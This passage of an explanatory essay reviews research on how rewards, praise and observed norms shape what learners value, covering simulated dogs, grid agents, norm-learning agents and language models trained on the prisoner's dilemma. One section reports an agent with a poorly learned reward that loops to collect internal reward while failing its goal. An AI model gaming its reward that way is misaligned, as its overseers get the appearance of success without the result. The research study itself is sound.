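A reward-maximising Fido therefore never enters the house. An action-signalling Fido goes in, because he takes each biscuit only as confirmation that stepping forward is right. Ho and colleagues call the loop a positive reward cycle. To remove it in this example, the owner must penalise each step back by more than 0.71 or give a biscuit only when Fido reaches the house. The dictator's option to cancel and repeat her equal split created the same kind of loop.

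People who want to train a reward-maximiser should avoid such loops, or remove one once they notice the learner repeating it. Ho and colleagues ran three sets of experiments with virtual dogs. Participants gave feedback on isolated actions, trained a dog programmed to improve over time, or trained learning algorithms of both kinds. In all three, people showed a strong bias towards using rewards and punishments as signals. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, an earlier conference paper, reports the same conclusion from two experiments. It may not be independent evidence, because Ho and colleagues say that they had already presented early versions of some of their data.

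A teacher could also create a loop because she doesn't foresee it. This explanation is plausible when people judge one action at a time, but less plausible when they can watch an algorithm respond to their feedback. A bigger limitation is that the participants were teachers. They taught as if learners interpret praise, but that doesn't prove that learners do.

In *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference* (2021), Sarin, Ho and colleagues argue that people treat punishment as a message to interpret. They report that people expect a harmless punishment that communicates something to work as well as a harmful one. If punishment worked only as an incentive, a harmless one should do little. But the finding is about people's expectations, which may be wrong.

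Even if praise is a signal, it is unclear whether it teaches people to value acts or outcomes. Fido's owner gives him biscuits for steps along the path because she wants him in the house. If he takes each biscuit as approval of a step, he learns something about acts. If he asks why she approves of these steps, he may realise that she wants him indoors, and find another way in when the path is blocked. The action-signalling model can't predict which a learner will do, because it infers only a policy, and a policy that leads to the house is consistent with both interpretations.

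### An internal reward that replaces the caregiver's

Researchers can't observe a child's reward function, but they can specify one for a simulated agent, or specify how the agent learns one. *Value Internalization* (Rong and Kleiman-Weiner, 2024) uses this approach to model what happens when a caregiver who has been giving rewards goes away.

The agent moved around a small grid with a green square and a few obstacles. Each move forward carried a penalty of 0.045, and a simulated caregiver gave the agent a reward of 0.4 for reaching the green square. After 6,000 episodes the caregiver left, and an ordinary learning agent soon stopped reaching the square. This was sensible, because moving still carried a penalty and the square no longer brought any reward.

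Rong and Kleiman-Weiner gave another agent a separate neural network that learned to predict the caregiver's reward from the state and the action. Once the caregiver had left, the agent used these predictions as its reward:

R = reward from the environment + caregiver's reward if present, or predicted reward if absent

This agent kept reaching the green square as often as an agent whose caregiver had stayed. It could also learn in new surroundings without anyone rewarding it. After training with one obstacle and then practising alone on grids with five, it did better than an agent that had stopped learning after the one-obstacle phase. It did not differ significantly from an agent that still received the caregiver's rewards, but ten runs of each may be too few to detect a small difference.

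Rong and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that a learned reward may transfer better than a learned policy because the reward network only has to detect success. To reach the square on an unfamiliar grid, a policy has to get a whole sequence of moves right, whereas an agent with a learned reward can work out the moves by trial and error. People entering a new situation could benefit in the same way from a changed R and not just a set of habits.

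However, a poorly learned reward can do harm. When the researchers trained the network on a twelfth of the data, the agent collected more and more internal reward while reaching the green square less often. It had learned to go round in loops. Unlike Fido's loop, which came from the owner's biscuits, these loops came from errors in what the agent had learned about its caregiver's rewards.

In another simulation, the caregiver rewarded the agent when a second player reached the green square. A boulder blocked the second player's path, and the agent could pick it up and move it. After the caregiver left, the agent with the reward network kept helping in new grids, while the ordinary agent stopped.

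Here the caregiver rewarded an outcome. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner note that it might be more natural to praise the agent as soon as it has moved the boulder, since its part is then over. But an agent that took this praise at face value would conclude that moving boulders was the goal. It might move boulders that were in nobody's way, and have no reason to help a player stuck behind a locked door. To avoid this mistake, the agent would need to distinguish approval of a means from approval of an end. Children face the same problem, because human caregivers often praise acts even when they care about the results.

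The simulation doesn't fully establish that the helpful agent valued the outcome. The agent's network received both the state and the action, so it could have learned to reward some combination of the two. One could test this with grids where the second player can reach the square without help. If the agent gets its internal reward even when it has done nothing, it values the outcome.

The simulation shows that a learner with a separate model of its caregiver's rewards can keep what it has learned. It is not evidence that people internalise values this way, because the researchers built that model into the agent. They also stopped training the model when the caregiver left, so nothing could make the internal reward fade.

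### Learning norms by watching others

In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, 2024), simulated agents learned norms by watching what others did, without praise or punishment. They could collect apples from their own and other agents' land, and a river became polluted unless somebody cleaned it. Each agent assumed that the others mostly followed a shared set of norms while pursuing their own interests. If an agent passed up something it would be expected to want, a norm might explain why.

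For example, suppose an agent would take apples from a neighbour's land 90 per cent of the time if no norm forbade it, and 5 per cent of the time if one did. An observer who thinks the norm has a 5 per cent chance of existing sees someone walk past the apples. Walking past is 9.5 times as likely if the norm exists (95 per cent against 10 per cent), so the observer raises the probability of the norm to 33 per cent. After seeing a second agent walk past, the observer raises it to 83 per cent.

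Whether the observer obeys a norm depends on this belief and on the penalty she attaches to breaking norms. In Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's model, an agent multiplies this penalty by the probability that the norm exists and subtracts the result from its reward. If an apple is worth 1 and the penalty is 2, the observer takes the apple at a probability of 33 per cent, since the expected penalty is 0.67, and leaves it at 83 per cent, when the expected penalty is 1.65. This is an abstract-rule reward, because the same penalty applies to whatever the agent thinks the norm requires. To save computation, the simulated agents used shortcuts, such as obeying every norm whose probability passed a threshold.

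The norms themselves involve both actions and outcomes. A prohibition forbids an action that leads to a certain kind of state, such as moving onto a patch of someone else's land that has apples on it. An obligation has a condition that triggers it, an end state that discharges it and a time limit. For example, an agent in the role of cleaner must have cleaned the river within 20 steps of finding it more than 30 per cent polluted. The end state requires that this agent has cleaned the river, so the obligation still stands if another agent cleans it.

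Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan report that their agents needed orders of magnitude less experience than agents that learn habits from sanctions. The norms also survived as newcomers replaced experienced agents. These results show that someone who expects shared norms can learn them quickly from other people's behaviour, but they can't show how anyone comes to care about norms, because the researchers set how much weight the agents gave to following them. An agent that gave them no weight would learn the same norms and ignore them.

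Watching others can also teach a learner which outcomes matter. In Scheutz and Little's *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning*, a simulated shopper learns from demonstrations how to behave in a supermarket. It starts with very narrow rules, treating everything it hasn't seen as forbidden. If it has seen only one action in a state, it treats that action as obligatory. If it has seen several, it treats them all as permitted.

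The agent then compares demonstrations. Two shoppers may take different routes from the entrance but both end up with a basket, so the agent infers that a shopper must have a basket at some point, whatever route she takes. It infers in the same way that she must have paid for her shopping. It has moved from rules about particular actions to rules about states. People could draw similar conclusions when others reach the same result by different means. A child who sees her family divide cakes with a knife, sweets by counting and juice by pouring has some evidence that the aim is equal shares. If she only ever sees her father cut a cake in half, she can't tell whether the aim is to cut the cake or to make the shares equal.

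Scheutz and Little acknowledge that their agent can mistake an efficient action for an obligatory one. If every shopper takes the shortest route to the milk, the agent infers that the route is obligatory. Their experiment also does not support the idea that norms change rewards, because the agent removes forbidden actions from its options and then learns to shop as well as it can with the rest. This is closer to the last of Morris and Cushman's four explanations.

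### Rewarding outcomes or rules in social dilemmas

The computer scientists Elizaveta Tennant, Stephen Hailes and Mirco Musolesi have compared the two kinds of reward more directly in simulations of repeated social dilemmas, such as the prisoner's dilemma. A utilitarian player's reward is the total payoff to both players. A deontological player receives a penalty for defecting against someone who cooperated in the previous round.

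In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get $3 each, two defectors get $1 each, and a lone defector gets $5 while the other player gets nothing. If the opponent cooperates, the utilitarian reward is 6 for cooperating and 5 for defecting, and the deontological penalty applies to defecting, so both kinds of player do best to cooperate. They differ if the opponent always defects. The utilitarian player still cooperates, for a reward of 5 rather than 2, and the defector gets $5 every round. A player who receives only the deontological penalty has no preference between cooperating and defecting, because the penalty doesn't apply to defecting against a defector.

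They also differ if a lone defector gets $7. The two players then receive $7 in total when one defects and $6 when both cooperate. In a single round against a cooperator, the utilitarian reward is therefore higher for defecting, while the deontological reward still penalises it.

In 2025, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi extended this work to language models. They used similar moral rewards to train a model on the repeated prisoner's dilemma and found that some of the strategies it learned carried over to other games. They also used these rewards to make a model unlearn a selfish strategy.

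The reward used to train a model is not enough to establish what the model values. This kind of training uses the reward to adjust the model's policy, and the reward plays no part afterwards. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's agent, by contrast, kept its reward network and continued to learn from it. A language model that cooperates after training on total payoffs may have learned to seek high totals, to cooperate whatever the totals are, or to follow some pattern in the wording of the game. Testing it in games with different payoffs can help distinguish these possibilities, just as changing the probability that a choice takes effect can help distinguish them in people. But the results would describe that model and its training, and might not apply to children, because language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing before anyone rewards them and children learn from caregivers whose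 reward functions nobody wrote down.
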